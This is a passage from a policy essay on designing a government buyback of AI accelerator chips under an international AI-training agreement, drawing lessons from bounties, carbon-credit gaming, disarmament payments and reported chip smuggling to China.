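**Payment per unit of computing power** fits the purpose of an agreement better than payment per chip, but it is easy to exploit. Suppose a B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and the program pays $30,750 per H100-equivalent, the market price of a refurbished H100. The owner of a B300 would receive $76,875, almost $9,000 more than a new one costs. Cutting the rate to $27,000 would remove that profit, but H100 owners would get more by selling their chips elsewhere. Hashrate Index notes that the two models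 differ less in price than in performance, so any single rate is likely to be too high for one or too low for the other.

Manufacturers could go further and design chips to suit the pricing formula. If the formula counted only arithmetic speed, a company could collect the full payment for a chip that had many calculating units but too little memory to train a large model, even if nobody wanted to use it. Nvidia has already designed chips around the numerical limits in US export rules. Setting separate prices for a closed list of existing chip models would prevent this, though there would be some arguments over what belongs on the list.

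In a **reverse auction**, owners state the lowest payment they would accept and the program buys from the lowest bidders. Suppose five owners would accept $5,000, $12,000, $20,000, $28,000 and $60,000, and the program wants three chips. It could pay each of the three lowest bidders $28,000, the lowest bid it rejects. An owner with a single chip then does best by bidding honestly, because the bid affects whether they sell but not what they receive. Officials also don't have to guess owners' reservation values. But the $5,000 chip may be broken. And if the program were buying four chips, someone who can buy chips elsewhere for $22,000 could enter and displace the owner who wanted $28,000. Owners of hidden chips must also be willing to reveal themselves before they are sure of a sale.

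A **falling price** gives owners a reason to surrender a chip early if the payment will drop by more than the chip would earn in the meantime. The B300 in the earlier example nets about $3,400 a month in its first year, so an offer of $75,000 would have to fall by around 4.5% a month. A ban reduces the chip's income, so a slower decline would be enough. The schedule is hard to keep to. If few chips arrive, officials will be under pressure to raise the price, as the Americans did for Stingers, and owners who foresee this will wait.

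A sensible design would probably combine several of these rules. It would set a separate price for each existing chip model, based on the chip's value under the ban and capped at the current market price, and lower that price every month. An auction could help find the starting price, but each auction should cover only working chips of a single model.

### How generous to be

The best reason to pay more than the minimum is to collect chips sooner. A large hidden cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within days, so the savings from a lower price may not be worth an extra year of waiting. Paying an additional $10,000 per chip for 200,000 chips would cost $2 billion, which is small compared with the extinction risk that concerns the draft's supporters.

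Fairness also matters in setting the price. Many owners bought their chips legally, and some borrowed to do it. A small company that loses its main asset because governments changed the rules can reasonably claim what the asset was worth before the change, even if it would now accept less. Owners who think the payment is fair are also less likely to sue, lobby against the agreement or move their chips abroad.

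A program that raises its price must pay every seller more, including those who would have sold anyway. If 1,000 owners would each surrender a chip at $30,000 and 1,200 would at $40,000, the higher price costs $18 million more and brings in 200 extra chips, at $90,000 each. If traders bought half of those 200 to redeem them, each extra chip from an existing owner costs $180,000. A high price also gives smugglers more money to restock, and it may lead owners in other countries to hold out for the same terms.

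The case for generosity is therefore strongest for owners who can prove a legal purchase and cannot easily replace their chips. The government could compensate them without raising the redemption price for everyone, by settling their loans, paying to dismantle their servers or covering their losses on existing contracts. This help would be of little use to a trader who bought a chip last week, whereas an extra $10,000 on the redemption price would go to the trader too.

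## Shutting out chips made for the payment

Manufacturers can get another chip more cheaply than anyone else, so they have the most to gain from a redemption price that is too high. When past bounties, buybacks and carbon credits paid more for an item than it cost to make, some producers made more of it to collect the payment, though the most famous case is the worst documented.

### Bounties that brought in new supply

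The economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect in a 2001 book. In the story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred the snakes to collect the bounty, and the breeders released them when the payments stopped. The historian Michael Vann argues that the story cannot be proven, and nobody seems to have found records from the time that confirm it, so it illustrates the incentive but is poor evidence that anyone acted on it.

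The evidence is much better for Hanoi in 1902, which Vann researched in colonial archives. The French authorities feared an outbreak of plague and paid one cent for each rat's tail. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals so they could breed, and Vann also found reports of rat farms on the edge of the city. The government canceled the bounty. These records show that people produced rats for the payment, but not whether the city ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty.

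Researchers did track the population in a more recent case, at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia. In 2007 and 2008 the base paid hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Ditchkoff and colleagues (2017) found that the number of pigs rose during the program. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army, but the researchers mainly attributed the increase to other causes. Hunters put out bait, which fed the pigs and helped more of their young survive. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males, whose loss does little to slow breeding. The case is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than people often assume.

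A gun buyback in Utica, New York, paid for newly made items in August 2022. Hill (2022), in *Seller exploits gun-buyback loophole with help of 3D printer*, reports that a seller 3D-printed 60 auto sears, small parts that convert a gun into a fully automatic weapon, and traveled from West Virginia to sell them. The rules set a payment of $350 for each part, including a $100 premium for having no serial number, so the seller received $21,000 in gift cards. The state attorney general's office then gave staff more discretion over what an item was worth, and required any 3D-printed gun to be capable of firing more than once.

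The sale shows the danger of paying a fixed price for a cheap part without limiting how many one person can redeem. One sale doesn't prove that buybacks are futile now that people can print weapons, which is what the seller wanted to show. A chip program might want to pay a similar premium for chips it cannot trace, but anyone with a traceable chip could then earn more by scratching off the serial number.

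### Carbon credits for a waste gas

The best evidence comes from HFC-23, because the chemical plants that produced this gas had to report their output. HFC-23 is a waste product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. The United Nations used a figure of 11,700 for its warming effect, meaning that one ton warms the planet as much as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide over a century. Making 100 tons of HCFC-22 produces 1.5 to 4 tons of HFC-23. In the early 2000s, most plants in rich countries captured and destroyed the gas, while those in developing countries released it into the air.

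The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN program created by the Kyoto Protocol, gave plants in developing countries a reason to stop. It issued one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their emission limits.

Wara (2008) calculated in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* what these credits were worth to a plant. At €10 a credit, destroying the waste from making one kilogram of refrigerant earned €3.51 and cost about €0.09. The refrigerant sold for around €1.60, so a plant could have given it away and still made a profit.

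The nineteen participating plants expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth roughly €820 million at about €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year.

A plant could earn more credits by making more refrigerant, or by running its process so that each kilogram of refrigerant came with more waste. The program's rules limited both. UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, a 2010 paper from the UN climate body's technical panel, explains how:

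- A plant qualified only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004.
- It could earn credits on no more refrigerant each year than it had made in its best year of that period.
- The waste rate used to calculate its credits could not exceed 3%, or the plant's lowest annual rate in that period if that was lower.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* that regulators announced the program in 2003 but counted production through 2004 under these rules. Plants could therefore raise their future limits by producing more after the announcement.

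Wara found that the participants' output grew by 50% over a period when analysts had expected 33% growth. Some plants could switch from making other gases to making the refrigerant, so expanding might have been fairly easy. But demand was also growing, and Wara says the public data cannot show which of the two explains the increase.

### What the plants did at the limits

The plants' later behavior is harder to explain by demand. In 2010 the environmental group Carbon Market Watch asked the UN to change the rules and supplied data from individual plants. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) describes one plant that made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit. The plant then cut production or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year.

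At eleven plants, the waste rate stayed at or just above the level used to calculate credits. A lower rate would have reduced their credits, but a higher one would not have earned them any more. Before the program, the rates at most plants had varied much more.

The most convincing comparison comes from a single Chinese plant, which reached its limit early and could earn no credits for the next five months. During those months its waste rate fell to 1.1%, although it was making a normal amount of refrigerant. Its lowest annual rate before the program had been 1.64%, and its rate stayed above that level while it could earn credits. The plant evidently could produce less waste but did so only when it could no longer earn credits from it.

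*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), a journal article, similarly found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that the program's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. The UN panel counted twelve plants that stopped at their limits, six that went past them and two that produced less than they could have claimed for.

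The plants that stopped at the limit were probably producing for the credits, but the count can also be read as evidence that the limit kept them from producing more. The six that continued must have had customers for the refrigerant.

Munnings and colleagues also defend the program by comparing the credits issued to twelve plants with estimates of what those plants would have emitted without it. In their middle scenario, the plants earned credits for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 that would not have existed without the program. This error was nearly canceled out by another 5,941 tons that the plants destroyed without receiving credits, because their limits stayed fixed while their output would have grown.

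The result depends heavily on how fast emissions would have grown. Under the lowest growth assumption, the program issued credits for 7,977 tons more than it eliminated, while under the highest it eliminated 34,000 tons more than it credited. The middle scenario uses a growth rate suggested by one industry expert.

Even if the errors did cancel out, a chip buyback could not expect the same result. Once a plant had bought the equipment to destroy its waste, destroying more cost almost nothing, so it had little reason to stop when the credits ran out. A chip owner would have to give up something valuable to surrender a chip for free, so unpaid surrenders would not offset the loss from paying for newly made chips.

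### What happened without the limits

Four Russian chemical plants show why the limits mattered. They earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another powerful greenhouse gas, SF6, under Joint Implementation, a sister program for industrialized countries. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that three of the plants had their safeguards removed and the fourth never had any.

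The researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that all the plants then raised their waste to unprecedented levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes one plant where waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%. The plants' output of useful products did not rise to match.

Schneider estimates that 28 to 33 million of the 54 million credits the Russian plants received, more than half, were for waste that the plants would not otherwise have produced. For plants with limits, Munnings and colleagues estimate shares from under 1% to 28%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different methods and the Russian figure includes a second gas, but it suggests that even badly designed limits prevented a great deal of abuse.

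Russia approved its own plants' credits and had little reason to be strict, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse and it could easily meet its emission target. China's government taxed HFC-23 credits at 65%, and Wara reports that the resulting fund was soon worth more than $2 billion. The tax reduced the incentive to make refrigerant purely for credits, though Wara calculated that the incentive would return if the credit price rose above €15. The tax also gave the government a financial interest in the continued issuing of credits. An international chip fund that let national governments certify chips for payment would create the same conflict of interest.

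### Why it is hard to refuse

The obvious defense is to announce that the program will not pay for anything newly made. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's article, Calel (2011) uses a simple game to explain why producers may not believe the announcement.

A company first decides whether to build a polluting plant that is profitable only with credits. If it builds one, the regulator decides whether to issue them. The regulator would prefer that the plant didn't exist, but once it does, the company will release its waste gas unless it gets credits for destroying it. The regulator therefore issues the credits, and the company, expecting this, builds the plant. Calel finds that repeating the game doesn't help, because the regulator keeps issuing credits to a company that builds every time.

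If the program refuses to buy a newly made chip outside anyone's control, the maker might sell it to the operator of a hidden cluster. Officials facing a warehouse of 10,000 such chips would be under great pressure to make an exception, and the next manufacturer would expect one too.

The rules continued to deny credits to new refrigerant plants. In a decision recorded by the UNFCCC, governments recognized that crediting these plants could raise world production of the refrigerant. Munnings and colleagues say the common belief that the program led companies to build new plants is wrong.

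Refusing credits had a serious downside, though. The UNFCCC's 2011 paper *Approaches for AM0001* estimates that production lines that could not earn credits made 288,000 of the 558,000 tons of refrigerant produced in developing countries in 2009. If all those lines had a waste rate of 3% and released their waste gas, the warming effect would have equaled that of about 100 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

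A chip program could refuse to pay for new chips with much less risk if every new chip already had to go from the factory into a monitored facility, because a chip whose claim was turned down would still be under inspection. Tracking new chips this way would make it easier for officials to keep their promise not to pay and harder for anyone to divert the chips.

The gas program shows how long a bad rule can last. Its board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after the UN panel confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). In November 2011 the board cut the credits allowed by two-thirds, according to EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). The EIA, a campaign group, objected that plants would still have a reason to overproduce. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using these credits from December 2012,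 and the European Union barred them after April 2013. The credits had been flowing for about seven years by the time of these bans.

While revising the method, the panel considered a higher credit limit for plants that also destroyed the gas from production lines that did not qualify for credits. This would have opened a new loophole, because a company without such a line could have built one just to get the higher limit. The panel therefore proposed to require that at least one such line above a minimum size already exist.

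Governments can also require the cleanup instead of paying for it. Since October 2022, the US Environmental Protection Agency has limited each production line's HFC-23 emissions to 0.1% of the amount of the chemical the line is meant to make. A rule like that gives nobody a reason to produce more waste. It works because officials know where the plants are, as they do with the leading chip factories.

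### What one more chip costs

Hanoi's rat catchers, the seller in Utica and the refrigerant plants could all get another eligible item for less than the program paid, and they had the means to produce many. A chip program is at risk if sellers can do the same with accelerators.

Raymond James, an investment bank, estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $3,320 to make. Epoch AI has put the figure for the H100's successor, the B200, at around $6,400. Both are rough estimates that cover parts and assembly but not chip design or software.

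Hashrate Index found a board with eight H100s on sale for $179,000, or about $22,400 a chip, which is nearly seven times the estimated manufacturing cost. Even if the true cost were three times the estimate, the price would be more than twice the cost.

That gap matters less while the factories are running at full capacity, because a company that redeems a chip gives up a sale at the market price. But if a ban reduces orders, the factories have spare capacity, and the cost of supplying one more chip falls from the market price toward the cost of manufacturing it.

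Suppose a ban reduces the value of a hidden B300 to $28,000, as in the earlier example with a 20% yearly chance of discovery, and the program pays slightly more. If a B300 costs $10,000 to make (an invented figure, well above the estimate for a B200), a manufacturer with idle capacity could earn about $18,000 on each chip it redeemed, or about $1.8 billion on 100,000 chips.

A successful ban lets a buyback program pay less to the owners of hidden chips, but it also makes it more attractive to manufacture chips just to redeem them. The effect would be smaller under an agreement like the MIRI draft, which preserves some demand for new chips by letting owners keep running existing models.

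The UN panel had a similar concern about the refrigerant market. In 2007 governments agreed to phase out most uses of HCFC-22 faster. The panel warned that if demand fell below the amount on which plants could earn credits, the credits would encourage plants to overproduce, up to limits that had been modest in a growing market. A chip program should therefore avoid giving manufacturers a redemption quota based on past sales. If a company sold a million chips in the year before a ban and then lost half its customers, under such a quota it could still be paid to make the half million chips it could no longer sell.

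### Who can make one

Very few companies can take advantage of that margin, because one or a few firms dominate each stage of making an accelerator.

TSMC prints the processors onto silicon wafers with ASML's lithography machines. The high-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips, built that way so that data reaches the processor quickly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its three makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

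An advanced packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC's process is called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten say no alternative matches its scale or its yield (the share of finished chips that work).

Unlike printing a gun part or raising a rat, making an H100 requires all of these stages, so inspectors can block a manufacturer at any one of them. A company with processors but no memory cannot make a working chip, and neither can one that has both but nowhere to package them.

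The size and complexity of these plants are why Koopmanschap and Barten rule out secret production of leading chips today. They describe three controls that they consider sufficient with today's technology:

- Inspectors follow every new chip through manufacturing, testing and packaging until a monitored facility installs it.
- Governments normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system.
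- Any factory whose output inspectors cannot track has to stop production.

If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt the production of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few factories and suppliers are involved.

The argument is persuasive on the technical question, but it doesn't address legal, commercial and political obstacles. Stopping TSMC's advanced production would also cut off the supply of processors for phones and computers, unless inspectors could separate them from AI chips. Governments could more easily close the packaging lines for accelerators or stop deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since fewer other products depend on them.

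But secrecy does not matter if the buyback accepts new chips. Production controls must therefore start before the first payment. If they cannot, the program should exclude all chips made after a cut-off date.

### Factories outside the agreement

The production controls work only where governments enforce them. China matters most because it has its own chip industry. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators without ASML's most advanced machines. Its older equipment has to print the finest patterns in several steps, which raises costs and reduces the share of chips that work. Memory has been another constraint, and Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory bought before export controls tightened.

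If China joined the agreement, inspectors could track its factories along with TSMC's. If it did not, a program that paid for Ascend chips could end up buying newly made ones. High production costs would only partly deter this, because a government that wanted to expand its chip industry might subsidize the factories. The payments could then help finance production that the agreement does not control.

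The simplest answer is to pay only for chip models that no outside factory can make. That would exclude Ascend chips, including any already smuggled into member countries, some of which might be worth collecting. The program could buy those chips from owners who can show they had them before the announcement, or seize them without payment. It could also pay too little to make new production worthwhile, although owners of existing chips might then sell them elsewhere.

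China might also join the agreement and later leave, or increase its output while negotiations continued. A program that began when Chinese factories made few eligible chips would need to check regularly whether that was still true.

### Half-finished and unsold chips

On the day of the announcement, factories and warehouses will hold chips at every stage of production. Finishing a mostly made chip costs a company much less than making one from the start.

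The table shows this for a chip that costs $6,400 in total, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for a B200. The split of that cost between the stages is invented, and the example assumes that the company cannot sell its parts or use them for anything else.

| What the company has | Already spent | Cost to finish | Profit if the program pays $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $6,400 | −$1,400 |
| A finished processor | $1,000 | $5,400 | −$400 |
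| A processor and its memory | $4,400 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| A finished, unsold chip | $6,400 | $0 | $5,000 |

The last column leaves out money the company has already spent, because the company cannot get it back by stopping. A payment of $5,000 would be too small for anyone to start making a new chip, but large enough for a company to package all the processors and memory it had in stock.

Governments could prevent manufacturers from finishing chips just to collect the payment by sending inspectors to count unfinished parts when the agreement begins. They could then buy the parts, store them, or let manufacturers use them in chips for monitored facilities. Destroying a processor before packaging also saves the cost of finishing it. Paying a manufacturer for its loss on unfinished parts would be cheaper than redeeming the finished chips, and would give it no reason to finish them.

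Finished but unsold chips need different treatment because they already work. Inspectors would want them controlled even if nobody could claim payment for them. Since their location is known, a government could order the manufacturer to store them or sell them only to monitored facilities. Compensation might still be fair, but it should come from a separate settlement. If a manufacturer could redeem unsold stock through the buyback, it would have a reason to present newer chips as part of that stock.

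The refrigerant plants had a chance to raise their limits after hearing of the program, which suggests that the count should use shipping and production records from before serious talk of a buyback began. Otherwise a manufacturer might respond to early rumors by starting thousands of extra wafers, which would be half-finished in its factory when the inspectors arrived.

### Salvaged parts and repairs

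A repair shop may be able to turn broken hardware into a working accelerator by moving memory from one damaged unit to another or replacing a failed component on the circuit board. Far more people can do this than can make a new chip, so broken hardware could become a source of chips for redemption.

Let *W* be the payment for a working chip, *B* the payment for a broken one and *R* the cost of a repair. An owner who plans to redeem the chip gains by repairing it first if:

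*W* − *B* > *R*

Suppose the program pays $28,000 for a working chip and $3,000 for a broken one, and a repair costs $2,500 (all invented figures). Repairing a broken chip before selling it adds $22,500 to the owner's profit. To remove that incentive, the program would have to pay at least $25,500 for broken chips, and that price would attract broken chips from scrapyards around the world.

The program should probably tolerate some repairs. A chip that someone can fix for $2,500 could have been added to a hidden cluster, so removing it has some value. It would be worse if a shop turned parts that nobody would otherwise have used into a chip worth $28,000. Officials could discourage this by paying less for units that have clearly had major repairs, though identifying these units would take skilled inspectors.

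Paying for separate parts would be a more serious mistake. If the program paid separately for a processor, its memory and its circuit board, owners could strip a chip and sell the pieces one at a time. They might also redeem the cheap pieces and keep the processor, much as Hanoi's catchers handed in tails and kept the rats. It would be better if the program paid only for complete units and could keep or destroy every part of them. Inspectors could still accept loose parts without paying for them.

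### Older and weaker chips

Finding a factory is easier for older designs. Nvidia's V100 and A100 used earlier manufacturing processes than the H100, and more companies can now match those processes. A newly made chip of that kind would be less powerful than an H100, but a buyback program that accepted it might still pay more than it cost to make.

The production controls also become less reliable for weaker chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become possible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because simpler chips would be enough. They add that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden clusters using its chips. But by the time a buyback is most needed to reach those clusters, it might have to pay for chips that somebody could make in secret.

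A closed list of existing models, as suggested for setting prices, would stop companies from inventing chips for the program but not from making more of the listed models. The UN panel found that operators of refrigerant plants had a strong incentive to keep them open past their normal lifetimes, because a new plant could not earn the credits that the old one did. A chipmaker could similarly keep an old model in production because its replacement was not on the list.

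Chip models that are out of production are safer to buy back, because restarting a production line is expensive. The manufacturer may need to prepare the factory again and find a type of memory that suppliers no longer make. If restarting costs *K* and each redeemed chip brings in *m* more than it costs to make, the manufacturer has to redeem more than *K*/*m* chips to make a profit. For example, if restarting cost $20 million and the margin were $1,000 per chip (both invented figures), it would have to redeem more than 20,000 chips.

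The program could use this to limit how many chips of each discontinued model it buys. If it bought no more than 10,000 in the example above, a manufacturer that restarted production would lose at least $10 million. A limit on each seller would not work as well, because the manufacturer could spread its chips among several companies.

A total limit would exclude some genuine owners if more than 10,000 chips were offered for sale. Officials could raise the limit after checking who had used it up, but manufacturers might expect an increase. The program could reduce that risk by lowering the price whenever it raised the limit. If the program cut the payment by $600 and accepted another 10,000 chips, a manufacturer's margin on each additional chip would fall from $1,000 to $400. Even if the manufacturer redeemed all 20,000 chips, its margins would total $14 million, less than the $20 million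 cost of restarting production.

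## Preventing arbitrage between countries

A trader who cannot make an accelerator may still be able to bring one in from a country where it costs less. Chip prices differ so much between countries that this could be very profitable. Governments in West Africa faced a similar problem when neighboring countries offered fighters different sums to disarm.

### Disarmament in Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire

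After Liberia's warring parties signed a peace agreement in August 2003, UN peacekeepers helped run a disarmament program. Each fighter who enrolled received $300 in two installments, plus a place in school or job training. Neighboring Côte d'Ivoire planned to pay each fighter $900. According to the BBC report *Ivory Coast's Difficult Disarmament* (Pawson, 2004), the Ivorian program expected 30,000 fighters and would spend about $27 million on them.

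The Ivorian official in charge attributed the difference between Côte d'Ivoire's $900 payment and Liberia's $300 payment to the cost of living, saying that $300 in Liberia was like $2,500 in Côte d'Ivoire. By that estimate, $900 bought less in Côte d'Ivoire than $300 did in Liberia. But a Liberian who collected the $900 and took it home would have had three times as much to spend as one who disarmed in Liberia. Adjusting payments for local prices is fair to residents, but it gives people from countries with lower payments a reason to cross the border.

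Several reports say that weapons crossed between Liberia and Cote d'Ivoire. In July 2004, *Arms recovery in Liberia is connected to the one in Cote d'Ivoire*, from the Catholic news agency Fides, reported that arms dealing had started between the two countries. That month, peacekeepers began disarming fighters in southeastern Liberia who were reportedly running weapons over the border (OODA Loop, 2004). A year later, a researcher told VOA that weapons were reportedly still leaving Liberia because fighters expected to profit. None of these accounts gives the number of weapons moved, and at least one relies on secondhand reports.

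The Ivorian program missed its March 2004 start date, and VOA still described the $900 payment as a plan in July 2005. People were therefore moving weapons to get a payment that nobody had yet received.

A UN officer had assured Pawson that outsiders would gain nothing, because the mission had a list of every fighter on both sides and would take weapons from anyone else without paying. Such a list can keep out foreign fighters, but it does little to keep out foreign weapons, because a Liberian could sell a rifle to an Ivorian on the list. A chip program that checks only whether the seller is a local company would likewise do little to keep out foreign chips.

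### Who enrolled in Liberia

Human Rights Watch's *Problems in the Disarmament Programs in Sierra Leone and Liberia* (2005) reports that Liberia's own disarmament program had enrolled 103,019 people, though it had budgeted for 38,000. They had handed in only 28,222 working weapons.

Someone without a gun could enter the program by handing in 150 rounds of ammunition. *Disarmament*, from the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database, reports that the program had collected about 6.2 million rounds by November 2004, which would have been enough to admit about 41,000 people.

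Some of those who tried to enroll were foreigners. In June 2004, police in Sierra Leone stopped a truck whose passengers, some of them schoolboys, said they were footballers on their way to a match. The police took 38 of them in for questioning, and several admitted that a former rebel had recruited them to disarm in Liberia and split the money.

Foreigners, however, probably account for only a small part of the excess. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on inter-mission cooperation and possible cross-border operations* (2005) counted just over 600 foreign fighters waiting to go home from Liberia, less than 1% of those enrolled. The true number was surely higher, because the count would have missed people who lied about their nationality. But Human Rights Watch mainly describes commanders bringing in people who had never fought, in return for a share of the payment. Loose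 entry rules therefore seem to have added more to the excess than the open border did.

The large number of participants also left less money for the real fighters. The program cut its budget from $1,400 per person to just under $800, and about 47,000 people were at risk of getting no training. Aid workers told Human Rights Watch that some children who had never been in a war joined an armed group in Côte d'Ivoire because they expected a payment for leaving it.

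UN officials first hoped to align the programs. The United Nations' *Progress report of the Secretary-General on ways to combat subregional and cross-border* (2005) said a regional strategy should reduce the movement of fighters and weapons. Three weeks later, however, the report on cooperation between the missions said the payments would be hard to equalize because they reflected local wages and living costs and came in different mixtures of cash and services. It suggested that strict, well-publicized entry rules might be more realistic.

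### California's bottles and Munich's plutonium

Even a difference of a few cents per item can make smuggling profitable if the goods are plentiful. California adds 5 or 10 cents to the price of most bottled and canned drinks and refunds it when someone returns the container. Nevada and Arizona charge no deposit, so an empty can is worth more on the California side of the border.

The Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that Californians had bought about 8.5 billion cans the year before and that the state had paid refunds on 8.3 billion, a return rate so close to 100% that it is hard to believe. State officials estimated that fraud cost around $40 million a year, and some people in the industry thought it was several times higher. In 2023 the state's attorney general charged eight members of one family with taking $7.6 million by redeeming containers from Arizona.

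California lets one person redeem at most 100 pounds of aluminum a day, which is roughly 3,200 cans worth about $160. At that rate, collecting $7.6 million from cans alone would take more than 47,000 visits, so a fraud on this scale almost certainly needs help from somebody at a recycling center. A chip program with a limit per seller would depend just as much on the honesty of its staff.

In the California case, traders responded to a payment meant for someone else. A government that offers to buy contraband in order to find it can also draw it into the country. In August 1994, German police arrested a passenger who had flown from Moscow to Munich with about 360 grams of plutonium. Undercover agents, helped by Germany's foreign intelligence service, had posed as buyers and reportedly discussed paying more than $200 million for a larger quantity.

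The magazine Der Spiegel later accused the intelligence service of staging the affair. Critics argued that there was no sign of a real buyer, so the agents had created the demand that brought the plutonium to Germany. In a parliamentary inquiry, the governing parties cleared the service, but the opposition disagreed. Defenders of the operation could reply that somebody had stolen plutonium, and that a real buyer might have found it later.

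Chips already have many real buyers, so undercover offers would not create the whole market. But an undercover agent in Shenzhen who orders a hundred B300 servers for delivery in two months is paying for a hundred servers to be brought across the border. Buying only chips that the seller can show at the time of sale would be safer.

### How chips reach China

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, well above the top of the MIRI draft's older estimate.

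Some of the evidence comes from customs records. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships the server to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan reports.

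Many of those servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China. But the ones coming through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which only AI servers could explain. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in public records at about $11 billion or more in 2026, enough to buy 20,000 eight-chip B300 servers at the US price of about $550,000 each.

Nanos and colleagues believe that more chips reach China from the United States than from anywhere else, including Southeast Asia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

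Prosecutors describe similar methods in the four smuggling cases covered by *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). They say a front company buys the hardware legally in the United States, the paperwork names a customer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. The cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, involve eleven defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty.

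A single smuggling case can involve large sums. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles.

Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 in connection with 130 B300 servers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's rules should have made the scheme difficult. *倒卖B300* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, explains that buyers need Nvidia's approval and must declare how they will use the servers, and that orders of eight or more require a site inspection. The prosecutors allege that insiders at Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro helped the buyers get past these checks, and that the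 group set up a company in Japan as a transit point.

The $974 million in Faisal's four cases is about 9% of the trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026 alone, though the two figures cover different periods. The cases concern chips that prosecutors traced to China, often after they had arrived, so the share that authorities stop on the way is probably much lower.

### The November 2026 rule

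Chinese companies could often rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them, until a US rule restricting such rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that exporters would need licenses to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

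The rule left some owners with chips they could no longer use as planned. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers soon offered thousands of B300s they had intended for data centers serving Chinese customers. Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which should reduce the number passing through those countries.

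Thousands of chips have just lost their best legal customers, and a much higher price is available in China. If a buyback program paid close to the Shenzhen price for chips handed in there, these chips would probably be among the first to arrive.

### What a server costs in Shenzhen

The Washington Post reported on November 25, 2026, that sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server. The $3.4 million quoted earlier is the top of that range. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) describes this as five to six times the US price. Nobody had confirmed that the servers were genuine.

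Completing a purchase is much harder than finding an offer. The Chinese magazine followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had a thousand B300 servers in stock. He went to a hotel where an owner was said to be staying and found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting outside. One seller who claimed to have a server would sell it only if the buyer also ordered about eight more for later delivery. After two months, the broker had not closed a deal.

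The magazine also reports prices for later delivery. In a September 8 contract, a seller agreed to deliver servers within four to eight weeks for 10.3 million yuan each, or about $1.5 million. Sellers were asking more than 15 million yuan that month for a server they claimed to have in stock.

The table shows how the price changed during 2026. The last column gives the share of shipments that authorities would have to seize to eliminate the profit of a smuggler who pays $550,000 per server, ignoring all other costs and penalties. That share is 1 − $550,000/*P*, where *P* is the price in China.

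| Date in 2026 | Kind of price | Price in Shenzhen | Break-even seizure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Asking price, in stock | $0.8–1.0 million | 33–47% |
| Early August | Delivery in 8 to 12 weeks | $1.35 million | 59% |
| September 8 | Contract, delivery in 4 to 8 weeks | $1.5 million | 64% |
| September | Asking price, in stock | over $2.2 million | 75% |
| October 10 | Asking price, in stock | over $2.5 million | 78% |
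| Late November | Asking price, in stock | $3.0–3.4 million | 82–84% |

A program that valued a server at the November asking price might therefore pay twice what careful buyers had agreed to pay in September. Prices may really have doubled since then, but officials should check signed contracts and completed payments before assuming so.

### Why neither price works

Suppose a program pays $3 million for a B300 server in China. A smuggler can buy five servers in the United States for $2.75 million, lose four to customs and still profit if the fifth reaches the program.

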